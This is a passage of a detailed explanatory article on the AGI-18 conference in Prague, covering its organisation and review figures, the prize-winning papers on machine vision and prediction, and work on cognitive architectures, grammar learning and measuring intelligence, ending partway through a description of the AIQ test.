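# AGI-18: The Eleventh Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, Prague 2018

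## The conference series and how the 2018 meeting was organised

AGI-18 was the eleventh annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It took place in Prague from 22 to 25 August 2018, as one of three meetings within a larger event, the Human-Level AI conference (HLAI 2018). The AGI-18 proceedings contain 29 papers, on subjects including machine vision, language learning, robot memory, ethics and Kantian aesthetics. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, a non-profit organisation, runs the conference series for researchers who think that most of the AI field gave up its original aim.

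### What the term means

The AGI Society (2018) wrote on the conference's home page that the founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines with human-like general intelligence, but the task proved so hard that most of their successors turned to narrow AI. A narrow AI system is built for one specific kind of task, such as playing Go, while AGI can handle a wide range of problems as a human mind can. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, remarks that many researchers regard AGI as the original AI, and that they added the "G" to distinguish their work from the problem-specific work that had taken over the name.

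A more exact description comes from Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013), in *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. On their account an AGI system must operate in environments it does not know in advance, on tasks its designers did not have specifically in mind, and with the breadth of human abilities. This still leaves room for dispute over how general "general" is. Critics sometimes take the word to mean that a system can solve every problem, which no one in the field has proposed. Wang distinguishes three readings that researchers do hold:

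- An AGI can solve whatever humans can solve. This reading makes large language models the natural candidates, and its critics call it too centred on human beings.
- An AGI can solve whatever is computable. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, fits this reading exactly, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so nobody can run it.
- An AGI can try to solve any problem that it can represent. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, belongs here, and the usual complaint is that the standard is vague.

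Much of the work at AGI conferences concerns cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind in software that specify how memory, perception, reasoning and action fit together. ACT-R, for example, one of the projects in Wang's survey, stores its know-how as rules, and a rule becomes available when its conditions match the contents of the system's short-term buffers. If several rules match at once, an equation weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each to estimate its utility, and the system carries out the rule with the highest utility. Other equations use the context and how often ACT-R has used a fact before to determine whether it can retrieve that fact from memory, and how fast. Researchers who build cognitive architectures settle the overall design first and then fill in the modules. Others build separate abilities and then try to connect them, and still others, including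 Wang, start from one core technique and extend it step by step.

### From a 2006 workshop to an eleventh conference

The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop in Washington DC on 20 and 21 May 2006, which about 40 researchers attended. The AGI-18 home page is therefore not quite right to date the first conference to 2006, or to credit the AGI Society with organising the series from the start. Goertzel and Wang (2007) published the workshop's proceedings as *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, and Ben Goertzel's preface gives Bruce Klein most of the credit for the event. The participants disagreed about what AGI was and how to build it, but Wang writes that they agreed intelligence needed study as a many-sided whole. The workshop ended with panel discussions on how to make AGI responsible and how soon it might come.

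Mainstream AI researchers showed little interest, so the group set up its own conference. Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) edited *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*, the proceedings of the First AGI Conference, held at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. The 2018 meeting is the eleventh counting from that one. A journal followed in 2009, and the AGI Society came later. According to the Society's *Governance* page, its first board formed in September 2011, shortly after the Society did, with Goertzel as chair and Wang as vice chair. The series has continued since Prague, with AGI-25 at Reykjavík University in August 2025 and AGI-26 in San Francisco, which the Society's *Events* page lists for late July 2026.

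### The joint event

For most of its first decade the AGI conference was a small, separate gathering, though in 2013 it shared a site with IJCAI, the main international AI conference. Tarek Besold, an AI researcher then at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, wanted to bring it together with related conferences. The opportunity came in 2016, sixty years after the Dartmouth summer project that launched AI as a field, when IJCAI was due to meet in New York in July. The first joint conference, HLAI 2016, combined four events at The New School in New York on 16–19 July, with Besold as general chair. The organisers wrote on its website that they hoped to bridge "social and conceptual gaps" between communities with the same scientific goal.

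*Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18* (Besold, 2018) announced a second edition with three of the four events from 2016. The fourth, a workshop on AI and cognition, did not return. BICA, the conference on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures, had met every year since 2010 and drew on brain science, psychology, linguistics, ethics and the study of stories. NeSy, a workshop series that began in Edinburgh in 2005, was about combining neural networks, which had become very good at perception, with the symbolic methods that AI researchers associate with reasoning and planning.

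The local host was GoodAI, a Prague company that Marek Rosa, a maker of video games, founded in 2014 to develop general AI and funded himself. Its chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, told Velinger (2018), in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, that the city was chosen because the company was there. The AGI Conference's *Venue* page gives the Czech Technical University as the location. A preview in the Czech trade press, Technický týdeník's *Světoví experti se v Praze budou zabývat bezpečností samostatně uvažující umělé inteligence*, placed the joint event in the university's mechanical engineering faculty, the National Library of Technology and the Hybernia Theatre. The specialist programme ran from 22 to 24 August and the public one on 24 and 25 August, which explains why AGI-18 has an official fourth day with no AGI papers.

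Rosa (2018), in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, put attendance at over 500, with more than 40 speakers. The attendance figure covers the whole event, including the public programme. Neither Rosa nor GoodAI broke it down by meeting, so the number who attended AGI-18 is unknown.

Sources differ on who chaired AGI-18. The AGI Conference's *Call for Papers* lists Matthew Iklé, of Adams State University in Colorado and the AI company SingularityNET, as conference chair. Rafal Rzepka of Hokkaido University and Arthur Franz of the Odessa Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning chaired the programme committee, which reviewed the papers. Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, made up the steering committee, while Besold, Afanasjeva and her GoodAI colleague Daria Hvizdalova handled the organisation. GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*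 page, however, lists Goertzel as "AGI Conference Chair" and omits Iklé. GoodAI probably listed the leading figure of each series, since the page also lists Alexei Samsonovich for BICA and Artur d'Avila Garcez for NeSy, and the same three had formed the steering committee of the joint event in New York.

### How a paper got in

Authors could submit a regular paper of up to ten pages or a short technical communication of up to four. The only firm condition on content was that the work contribute specifically to the development of AGI. In 2018 the organisers asked authors for the first time to anonymise their submissions for review.

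Besold's call for papers in February set a deadline of 25 April, but the organisers eventually accepted papers until 14 May. They had promised decisions by 1 June, but on 4 June they posted an apology because some reviews had still not arrived. Authors then had until 22 June to deliver final versions. Springer published the 311-page volume, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), on 22 July, a month before the talks began.

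The proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, are volume 10999 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence. Their four editors, Iklé, Franz and colleagues (2018), report that at least two committee members reviewed each of the 52 submissions, and that 19 were accepted as talks and ten as posters. Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016), in a volume also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, give comparable figures for the previous joint event.

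| | AGI-16, New York | AGI-18, Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 67 | 52 |
| Reviewers per paper | 3 | 2 or more |
| Talks | 26 | 19 |
| Talks as a share of submissions | 39% | 37% |
| Posters | 10 | 10 |
| Talks and posters as a share of submissions | 54% | 56% |

Submissions fell by more than a fifth, and the committee was about as selective as before. The fall may not reflect shrinking interest in AGI, because AGI-16 ran back to back with IJCAI in the New York area, where many AI researchers already had a reason to be, and two years are too few to show a trend. The 37% acceptance rate in the preface counts only talks. The volume also prints the poster papers, so it includes more than half of the submissions.

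Of the 35 people on the programme committee, 11 were also authors in the volume, and between them they wrote or co-wrote 12 of its 29 papers. This overlap between reviewers and authors is hard to avoid in a small field. It is a good reason for anonymous review, but it also limits what anonymity can achieve, because reviewers can more or less tell which group wrote a paper on NARS or on OpenCog, the open-source cognitive architecture associated with Goertzel.

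In *AGI 2018* (2018), a short post about the meeting, Rzepka called the editing hard but fulfilling, thanked Goertzel for the invitation, and added that one such job was enough for a while.

### The programme

Each speaker had 15 minutes, and at the end of a session all its speakers formed a panel. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2018) divides the 19 talks into five sessions:

- algorithms, with two talks;
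- cognitive architectures, with three;
- modelling and evaluation, with four;
- philosophy, social sciences and knowledge acquisition, with four;
- computer vision, language learning and deep learning, with six.

The session for the ten posters lasted one hour on Wednesday. It came after a two-hour tutorial on intrinsic motivation, the study of drives, such as curiosity, that lead an agent to act without an outside reward.

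AGI-18 shared most of its keynote speakers with the other meetings. The preface lists seven, including Goertzel, Tomas Mikolov of Facebook AI Research, Dileep George of the company Vicarious and Thomas Parr of University College London. Two others, Paul Smolensky of Microsoft and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the US military research agency, also appear in the call from NeSy (2018) as keynote speakers for that workshop. Josef Urban gave the one lecture that the AGI meeting added, speaking on the Friday about mathematics and science in a form that computers can understand.

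The editors wrote their preface in the past tense but dated it June 2018, before the conference, so the events it lists were only planned. The organisers had cancelled one of them, a workshop on AI for space exploration and settlement, by 9 August. Joscha Bach, a researcher who works on cognitive architectures, led a panel on machine consciousness in the workshop's slot on the Wednesday afternoon. The June list already included the panel, next to the space workshop, so it was not a late replacement. The same list has a workshop on AI and blockchain, a symposium on AI safety and a demonstration session. None of these is on the AGI schedule, although the joint HLAI programme may have covered them. Afanasjeva mentioned one of the shared keynotes, Mikolov's, to Velinger during the conference, and Rosa published a photograph of George giving another.

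In the public "Future of AI" programme, Irina Higgins of Google DeepMind spoke about applying ideas from neuroscience to AI, and Ryota Kanai, head of the Tokyo company Araya, represented an approach to AGI through artificial consciousness. The programme also included Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs, who works on evolutionary algorithms and has argued that a search sometimes does better without a fixed objective. GoodAI added panels on investment and on an AI race, and polled attendees on when they expected human-level AI.

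### The editors' view of the field

Iklé and colleagues opened their preface by suggesting that 2018 might count as the year AGI became mainstream. Most of their evidence concerns publicity. They cite an online graduate course at MIT, articles in *Forbes* and a segment on the Discovery Channel. They also cite Hanson Robotics' robot Sophia, which had become a "robot citizen" in 2017, and the founding of SingularityNET in the same year. Goertzel worked for both companies, and both sponsored the conference. This is thin evidence that researchers elsewhere had taken up AGI. Afanasjeva was more cautious in her interview. She said that people working on narrow AI still greatly outnumbered those working on AGI, though more groups were beginning to turn to it.

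The editors were much cooler about the technology. Despite the enthusiasm, they wrote in the preface, current AI was "no more than advanced versions of classic statistics and machine learning". Goertzel had made a similar point in a lecture in Prague that May. Its abstract, in CIIRC's *Ben Goertzel talk*, describes a large gap between task-specific tools and true AGI. The editors added that breakthroughs were happening behind the scenes, but their list is odd given their complaint, because it includes deep learning, generative adversarial methods, reinforcement learning and transfer learning, which are all machine learning. They evidently thought these methods would lead to something more, perhaps in combination with others such as probabilistic programming and causal networks, but they did not say what would turn advanced statistics into general intelligence.

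They were right that AGI was about to become a mainstream goal, but few of the papers in their volume followed the approach that made it one. That approach was deep learning, the statistical tradition that the preface had played down and that later produced large language models. Wang notes that since ChatGPT, many people have come to treat AGI and large language models as the same thing. Wang disagrees and points to the other approaches that the AGI conferences still publish. The AGI Society now describes AGI as a former fringe idea that has become the defining goal of the field.

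## The two Kurzweil Prize papers on machine vision

Both Kurzweil Prizes at AGI-18 went to papers that used deep learning, the approach the editors had played down, and in both the authors thought it insufficient on its own. Alexey Potapov, of SingularityNET and ITMO University in St Petersburg, was the lead author of both. The AGI conference's *Prizes* page for 2018 lists four awards:

- Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Paper ($1,250), to Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2018), for *Vision System for AGI*.
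- Springer Best Paper Award (€1,000), to Mark Wernsdorfer, for *How Failure Facilitates Success*.
- Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Idea ($1,000), to Potapov, Zhdanov and colleagues (2018), for *Semantic Image Retrieval by Uniting Deep Neural Networks and Cognitive Architectures*.
- Prize for the best student paper ($250, from the OpenCog Foundation), to Ondřej Vadinský, for *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*.

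The 2018 page lists the winners but not who chose them. According to the AGI conference's *Kurzweil Prizes* (2010), the programme chairs chose the 2010 winners with input from reviewers, and Ben Goertzel, Marcus Hutter and the sponsor, Ray Kurzweil, ratified the choice. In 2013, the first Kurzweil Prize was for the paper of highest overall quality and the second was for the most creative and scientifically plausible idea about achieving AGI, according to the conference's *Prizes* page for that year. The organisers may have kept these arrangements in 2018, but no source confirms this.

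Iklé and colleagues list Potapov and two of his co-authors, Maxim Peterson and Oleg Scherbakov, as members of the programme committee. *Vision System for AGI* gives all six of its authors an affiliation with SingularityNET, one of the conference's sponsors, although the committee list puts Potapov at AIDEUS and the other two at ITMO. There is no evidence that any of them had a say in the prizes. Still, a small community was judging its own members' work, and outsiders might have judged it differently.

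### Seeing as inference

Potapov and colleagues began *Vision System for AGI* by complaining that builders of cognitive architectures mostly treated vision as a separate module to attach later. They said computer vision researchers worked on isolated tasks, such as detecting objects or recovering shape from shading, and seldom considered how the parts of a general vision system should fit together.

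The authors started from AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, which makes no distinction between seeing and the rest of thought. AIXI predicts its next observation from every program that could have produced its observations so far, and the weight of a program halves with each extra bit of length. Even rough approximations of AIXI can handle only inputs far simpler than images. To get a manageable problem, the authors supposed that the agent already has two models. An observation model, *o*, gives the probability of an image *x* when the scene is in a hidden state *z*. An environment model, *μ*, gives the probability of the next state, given the previous state and the agent's action *a*. Seeing then means working out the state of the scene from the image:

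P(zₜ | xₜ) = [ o(xₜ | zₜ) · ∫ μ(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(zₜ₋₁ | xₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁ ] / ∫ P(xₜ | zₜ) P(zₜ) dzₜ

The left side is the probability that the scene is now in state *z*, given the present image. The first factor on the right is the probability of that image if the scene is in state *z*. The integral beside it is the probability the agent gave *z* before it looked. For each state the scene might have been in a moment earlier, the integral multiplies the probability the agent gave that state by the chance that *z* would follow, then sums the results. The denominator scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with an expectation that changes from moment to moment, and it explains how people can use their expectations to fill in what the image lacks when they recognise furniture in a dark room they know well.

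### Why the authors wanted two kinds of model

A discriminative model maps data directly to an answer, such as an image to the label "cat", while a generative model can produce the data it describes, such as an image from a description of a scene. Most successful deep networks for recognising images in 2018 were discriminative. Potapov and colleagues compared such models to reflexes, which are very efficient at one task but of little use outside it. A discriminative model discards whatever does not help predict the label, so it needs labelled examples to learn from. A generative model has to keep enough information to redraw the image, so it can learn without labels by measuring how well it does this.

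Generative models are slow to interpret images, even in fairly simple cases, because the system must search through possible scenes for those that would have produced the image. The authors therefore wanted to combine generative and discriminative models. The discriminative part would work upwards from the pixels and quickly propose scenes that fit the image, while the generative part would work downwards from expectations and correct the proposals. A discriminative network cannot do this alone, because its training fixes its assumptions about which scenes are likely, whereas the formula requires new expectations at every step.

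The generative part would also protect old knowledge. If an AGI retrains its vision when it first sees snow, it may degrade its descriptions of objects it already knew. Requiring that it can still redraw the old images from those descriptions would limit the damage.

The authors called the question of how much to build in controversial and left it open. They saw no practical reason to make a system discover three-dimensional space for itself. But an AGI might have to interpret pictures of anything from atoms to galaxies, taken with unfamiliar instruments, and no ready-made graphics engine can produce all of those. The authors therefore concluded that the generative model must be trainable.

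They overstated their case against discriminative models in one respect. They said that what such a model has learned is difficult to transfer to a new task, and classed these models as narrow AI. Yet they noted that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did well on more specialised recognition tasks after some further training, which mostly changed the upper layers.

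### The tests on handwritten digits

The experiments address the narrower problem of whether a network that has learned to cope with rotation for some objects can apply this to others. Potapov and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and left out 6 and 9. They trained networks on six digits turned to every angle, but showed them 3 and 4 only within 45 degrees of upright. They then tested the networks on 3s and 4s that were roughly upside down.

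They compared two versions of the capsule network with an ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. Capsule networks, a design from Geoffrey Hinton's team, arrange neurons in groups that can record an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. The two versions differ in how they route information between the groups.

| Network | 3 and 4 within 45° of upright | 3 and 4 turned by 180° ± 45° |
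|---|---|---|
| Capsule network, dynamic routing | 99.04% | 1.05% |
| Capsule network, EM routing | 98.27% | 12.92% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | not given | 1.02% |

Random guessing among eight digits would be right 12.5% of the time, so the better capsule network performed at chance level. The other two networks did far worse, which means they systematically mistook upside-down 3s and 4s for other digits. The figures in the middle column somewhat overstate the networks' accuracy because they come from training images, but this matters little compared with a drop of more than 85 percentage points.

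The paper attributed the problem to fixed wiring. A part of a network that has learned an operation always receives input from the same neurons, so it cannot apply the operation to data that arrive elsewhere. Convolution relaxes this limit for shifts in position, because it repeats the same filters everywhere, but not for rotation. One workaround would be to leave rotation to the generative model, which could try different angles until the image made sense, much as people mentally rotate an object seen from an unusual angle.

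That requires a generative model that can rotate things, and the usual kind failed here as well. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it, to take an upright digit and the sine and cosine of an angle and draw the digit turned by that angle. This time they restricted the angles for 4 and 9. The autoencoder could turn a new 3 to any angle, but when asked for a 4 at an angle outside its training range, it drew a different digit. It had learned what each digit looks like at each angle rather than how to rotate digits in general. The same happened with shifts.

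Their remedy was a second-order network, in which the angle changes the strengths of the connections instead of entering as one more input. This network could draw the restricted digits at new angles and could also rotate a symbol that was not in its training data. It performed poorly only in the corners of the image, which had always been black in training. The prize paper's only evidence for these results is sample pictures.

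Numbers appeared in a companion paper from the same summer. Potapov, Shcherbakov and colleagues (2018), in *HyperNets and their application to learning spatial transformations*, gave the basic form of the network as

z = (softmax(a(φ)) ⊗ W) x

Here *x* is the input image, *z* the output image and *φ* the angle. A control network turns the angle into a set of multipliers, softmax(a(φ)), each of which scales one of the main network's weights, *W*. The angle thus selects the operation that the main network applies to any input image. For affine transformations, which can stretch, skew and shift an image as well as turn it, the reconstruction error was 0.0138 for the deep version, 0.0494 for the simplest version and 0.0606 for the autoencoder. The deep version also learned to set digits upright without being given the angle, and it kept 6 and 9 distinct in the paper's examples. The paper does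 not explain how, but people may write the two digits differently enough to make this possible.

The result is sound but small. The images measure 28 by 28 pixels and show one symbol each on a black background. The companion paper also discusses spatial transformers, a well-known technique that turns or rescales an image inside a network, but it compares its design only with the autoencoder. In the prize paper, Potapov and colleagues acknowledged such limits, calling their particular architecture "rather specialized" and saying that existing methods were far from enough for an AGI's vision.

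### Searching video with OpenCog

The second prize paper, by Potapov and colleagues, described a working program for finding video frames by their content, such as "a person inside a car". Neural networks could already name the objects in a picture, but the team considered a purely neural system that connects pictures with language "still not too practical" for this purpose. They used a neural network for vision and OpenCog for reasoning.

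The network was YOLOv2, which draws labelled boxes around the objects in an image in a single pass. It could recognise 80 categories of object. The researchers compared it with Deformable R-FCN, a slower type of detector, on their own footage. YOLOv2 made more mistakes, but it found more of the things someone might search for, such as items of clothing and parts of a room.

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in a graph called AtomSpace. A query is a small piece of graph with blanks in it, and OpenCog looks for places in AtomSpace where the piece fits. The search for "a person left of a car" shows how the parts work together:

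1. YOLOv2 examines a frame and finds a person and a car. Suppose that the person's box begins 120 pixels from the left edge of the picture, and the car's box begins at 300.
2. The program adds both boxes to AtomSpace and links each one to its label, its coordinates and its frame.
3. A rule describes any two boxes that belong to the same frame, where the left coordinate of one is greater than that of the other. Since 300 is greater than 120, OpenCog can conclude that the car is to the right of the person.
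4. The query describes a frame that contains a person, a car and this relation between them. The frame fits, so OpenCog returns it.

OpenCog can apply such rules to all the data in advance, or start from the query and work back to the rules that could establish it. The authors thought the second method more suitable because it avoids computing relations that no query needs. They defined similar rules for boxes that overlap or lie inside one another, which allowed queries such as "a vase on a table".

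The results depend on how accurately the boxes are drawn around objects. The rule for left and right, as printed, compares the left edges of two boxes, so a person standing in front of a car counts as left of it if the person's box begins one pixel further left. The paper reports several failures. In one frame, YOLOv2 detected a backpack that was not there. In another, it drew the box for a vase inside the box for the flowers, so a sensible query would have missed the frame.

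Potapov and colleagues illustrated successful searches for four queries, each involving two objects, but gave no accuracy figure and did not compare the program with any other retrieval system. Their examples show that the combination can work, but not how often, which is a reasonable basis for a prize for an idea. The program falls well short of what the same group recommended in *Vision System for AGI*, because information flows only from the detector to the graph. OpenCog could not use its stored knowledge to correct a doubtful box, though the group planned to add this.

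### From a loose combination to a tight one

The group's next papers addressed this weakness. In *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (July 2019), Potapov, Belikov and colleagues rebuilt OpenCog's rules for uncertain reasoning so that a chain of inferences becomes a computation of the kind neural networks perform. The system can then pass an error in the conclusion back along the chain and use it to adjust both its confidence in the premises and the formulas of the rules.

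A month later Potapov, Anatoly Belikov, Vitaly Bogdanov and Alexander Scherbatiy presented *Cognitive Module Networks for Grounded Reasoning* at AGI-19 in Shenzhen. Of the four, only Potapov had worked on the 2018 prize papers. The new framework connected OpenCog to PyTorch, a deep learning library, and its test case was visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture. The paper received the Springer Best Paper Award, according to the AGI conference's *Prizes* page for 2019.

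The four AGI-19 authors argued that the best systems for such questions were efficient but too narrow. One example was the model in *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018), which answered 99.1% of the questions correctly on CLEVR, a test of reasoning about simple computer-generated scenes. They showed how to rebuild existing models of this kind inside their general framework. This supports the framework's convenience and breadth, but a general framework is justified only if it also handles tasks that the specialised models cannot.

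Image search developed along the purely neural route that Potapov and colleagues had thought impractical. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, and a matching picture and sentence get similar lists, so a search engine can compare a typed description with millions of images. The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 also answer questions about a picture in ordinary language, with no separate detector or graph. CLIP and its early successors matched the objects in a description much more dependably than the relations between them. The OpenCog program had an advantage on "left of", because it applies the same explicit rule every time when the boxes are correct.

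CLIP also counts against the view that discriminative models belong to narrow AI. It cannot generate images and learns only which text goes with which image, yet it can sort photographs into categories without labelled examples of those categories.

For rotation, too, developers have mostly relied on more data, training networks on rotated copies of their images. This makes the networks reliable at the angles they have seen. The digit test instead measured whether a network that has seen six digits upside down can recognise a seventh upside down after seeing it only upright. Potapov has moved on to language models. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a paper by Alexey Potapov and Vita Potapova at AGI-25, *The Role of LLMs in AGI*.

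## Papers on learning, cognitive architectures and measuring intelligence

The other two prizes went to work outside deep learning: Mark Wernsdorfer's prediction method and Ondřej Vadinský's fixes to a test of machine intelligence.

### Using failed predictions

A robot's surroundings can start behaving differently without warning, and designers often deal with this by describing the surroundings in probabilities. In *How Failure Facilitates Success*, Wernsdorfer instead proposed a system that keeps several models, each making definite predictions, and uses a failed prediction to choose the next model.

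One of the paper's examples is a centrifugal governor, a device that steadies a steam engine by linking a spinning flywheel to the steam valve. Normally the flywheel's reading settles near 28 and the valve's near 62, and two simple equations predict each reading from the other. Suppose the valve sometimes sticks shut. The equation still predicts 62, but the reading is 0. The size of this error indicates a stuck valve, so the system doesn't have to predict when the valve will stick and can simply switch to a model that predicts 0 until it comes free.

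Wernsdorfer's semiotic model has two levels. The lower level consists of tables that give exactly one successor for each item. The upper level records which table to try next, depending on which one failed and at what point. The system builds both levels as data arrive and starts a new table when no existing one fits.

The test used a sequence of digits that counts up or down, with 9 and 0 treated as neighbours. After each digit there was a 20% chance that the direction would change. Wernsdorfer compared the semiotic model with a Markov model of order 1, which gives the probabilities of the next digit from the last digit only. The Markov model was right about 50% of the time, because a 4 on its own doesn't show whether 3 or 5 comes next. The semiotic model averaged about 69% over ten runs of 1,000 digits.

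Wernsdorfer wrote that the new model significantly outperforms Markov models of order *n*, but the test included only order 1. An order-2 model predicts from the last two digits. If these are 3 and then 4, the sequence is going up, and the next digit is 5 with a probability of 80%. The model has only 20 pairs of digits to learn, so its accuracy should soon approach 80%, the most any method can achieve when the reversals are random. A standard order-2 Markov model should therefore beat the prize-winning model by about 11 percentage points.

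However, the paper includes a stretch of 58 digits in which the direction reverses at 18 of 56 opportunities, or 32%. If the true rate were 20%, that many reversals would occur only about 2% of the time. If the rate were 32% throughout the test, a Markov model of order 2 would be right about 68% of the time, the same as the semiotic model. The test doesn't show that the semiotic model has an advantage over Markov models in general at either rate.

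A semiotic model may still have an advantage over a Markov model. It keeps using its current table for as long as the table works, whereas a Markov model uses only the last *n* steps. This would matter if two modes of behaviour looked the same on most steps and differed only occasionally. The digit test could not show this advantage, because counting up and counting down differ on every step.

### Models for predicting and for acting

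In *Cumulative Learning with Causal-Relational Models*, Thórisson and Talbot (2018) built a theory of learning around the problem that a model can predict well and still be useless to an agent trying to change something. They used "cumulative learning" to mean that a system keeps improving its knowledge in small steps as it works, without new knowledge erasing old knowledge.

Thórisson and Talbot's learner consists of many small models, each of which links a condition to a result. The learner can use a model forwards, to predict the result when the condition holds, or backwards, to plan how to get the result by bringing about the condition. They considered a cause with two effects that always appear together. Suppose a switch turns on both a lamp and a fan. The models "if the lamp is on, the fan is on" and "if the switch is on, the fan is on" both predict perfectly. But an agent that wants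 to stop the fan will find that removing the lamp does nothing, while turning off the switch works, so it deletes the model that links the lamp to the fan. Thórisson and Talbot argued that a learner that tests every model in both directions will tend towards true causes.

The argument requires an agent that can intervene. An agent that cannot reach the lamp never tests the false model as a plan, and it keeps the model because the model's predictions are correct.

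New models begin in a separate experimental set, where the system can try them without acting on them:

- After a correct prediction, the system tries a version of the model with a broader condition.
- After a wrong one, it divides the condition, keeps the old model where it worked and adds a new model for the cases where it failed.
- If it often uses several models in a row, it can merge them to save computation.

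A new model joins the working set only if it passes a comparison with the original. The paper described a successful division as strictly better than the model it replaces, but the system can check this only for situations it has met, so a broader condition that has passed every test may still fail later. The paper acknowledged that new evidence can overturn any model, which makes the design reasonable but weakens the claim that each change is an improvement.

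The paper reports no new experiment. It refers to earlier systems that used these methods but leaves open how general the methods are and how well they scale. Interest in learning through action has since grown for a more practical reason. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers who run out of good training data could use data their systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. Such data can in principle include the interventions that Thórisson and Talbot thought necessary, which a model cannot make when it learns only from a fixed collection of text.

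### Plans without a central controller

MicroPsi is a cognitive architecture for agents with their own motives. Earlier versions used a central program to carry out plans and notice when a step went wrong. In *Request Confirmation Networks in MicroPsi 2*, Bach and Gallagher (2018) replaced that program with a network whose units exchange messages only with their direct neighbours.

Each unit is one step of a plan. It has links to the larger step it belongs to, to its own sub-steps, and to the steps immediately before and after it. Execution works as follows:

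1. A unit that receives a request passes it on to its sub-steps.
2. In a sequence, each unfinished step sends the next one a signal that holds it back.
3. A working step sends "wait" to its parent, and a successful one sends "confirm" once no later step is holding back its report.
4. A parent that receives neither message treats the attempt as a failure and stops sending "wait" itself, so the failure spreads upwards.

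Sub-steps with no fixed order are alternatives that run at the same time, and the parent fails only if all of them fail. Bach and Gallagher treated perception in the same way. To recognise an object, the network requests checks for the object's parts, then for the parts of those parts, until it reaches the sensors.

In their demonstration, a camera photographed a handwritten arithmetic expression. A small neural network with 14 outputs, for the ten digits and four operators, identified each symbol. A conventional program then built a request confirmation network from the symbols, and its lowest units operated a calculator. For the number 12, for example, one unit entered a 1, and the next multiplied it by ten and added 2. If the symbols did not form a valid expression, a calculator step failed, which made the whole plan fail.

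Bach and Gallagher gave no accuracy figures, but noted that the answer to a valid expression is correct whenever the neural network reads every symbol correctly. A separate program formed the plan, so the demonstration shows only that the units can execute one without central control. Bach and Gallagher left learning and self-assembly to later work.

AI agents based on language models now often divide work in a similar way, with a neural network interpreting the problem and a calculator or code producing the exact answer. The language model also writes the plan, which fills the gap in the 2018 demonstration. But this means one component again controls everything, which Bach and Gallagher wanted to avoid.

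### Learning grammar from unlabelled text

In *Unsupervised Language Learning in OpenCog*, Glushchenko, Suarez and colleagues (2018) tried to extract a grammar from text alone, without anyone marking the parts of speech. They were not sure this could succeed at all without feedback or any connection between words and the world.

Their method starts by measuring how strongly each pair of words is associated:

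PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of all counted pairs in which *x* comes before *y*, p(x) is the share with *x* first, and p(y) is the share with *y* second. If p(x) and p(y) are each one in ten, the two words would form one pair in a hundred by chance. If they form eight in a hundred instead, the ratio is 8 and the score is 3 bits.

The program links the words of each sentence into a tree, choosing the links with the highest total score. It then groups words that have similar links, which ideally produces categories such as nouns and verbs, and writes rules for which categories can connect. In the sentence "I like you", for example, "like" links to "I" on its left and "you" on its right. Another verb with the same pattern might be placed in the same group.

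The researchers tested the method on two tiny artificial collections of text. One contained three-word statements of subject, verb and object in Turtle, a notation from web programming. The other contained English sentences of four or five words, none of them ambiguous. When the program gave more weight to words that were close together, its trees matched the expected ones by 92% for Turtle and 66% for English. Without this weighting, the figure was 50% for both. The final grammars handled Turtle perfectly. Depending on the settings, they could parse 50% to 100% of the English text, with a parse quality of 50% to 65%.

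Even these results overstate the method's performance. In some settings, the grammar learner used trees that the researchers had drawn by hand, so the learning was not always unsupervised. The team also tested the grammars on the same sentences they were learned from, and planned to use new text later. When the team tried a large collection of books, the method found sensible groups, such as proper names and numbers, but the data contained so much foreign-language text and other clutter that the team did not go on to learn a grammar from it.

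Large language models have since learned to write grammatical sentences in many languages without anyone supplying grammatical rules, mainly by predicting the next piece of unlabelled text. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, about two months before the conference. Such models do not, however, provide the compact, readable set of rules that the OpenCog team wanted. Researchers who share that aim now have to find out how a network that already handles grammar represents it. It is also unclear why these models need so much more text than a child hears.

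### A formula for intelligence and a test based on it

None of these papers offers a way to tell whether one system is more generally intelligent than another. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure in 2007, after surveying some 70 informal definitions. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward has a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent *π* can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in AIXI. An agent scores highly if it does well in a wide range of environments, with simple ones counting most. AIXI has the highest score of any agent.

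Nobody can calculate this score, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness therefore devised the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test, which generates random programs, lets the agent interact with each and averages the rewards. The test doesn't need to calculate the weights separately, because it picks each program's bits at random, so every extra bit of length halves the chance of generating a given program.

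The test programs are in BF, a language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which produces random symbols. In each round the program receives the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. The test runs each program twice, once with the sign of the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random should score zero.

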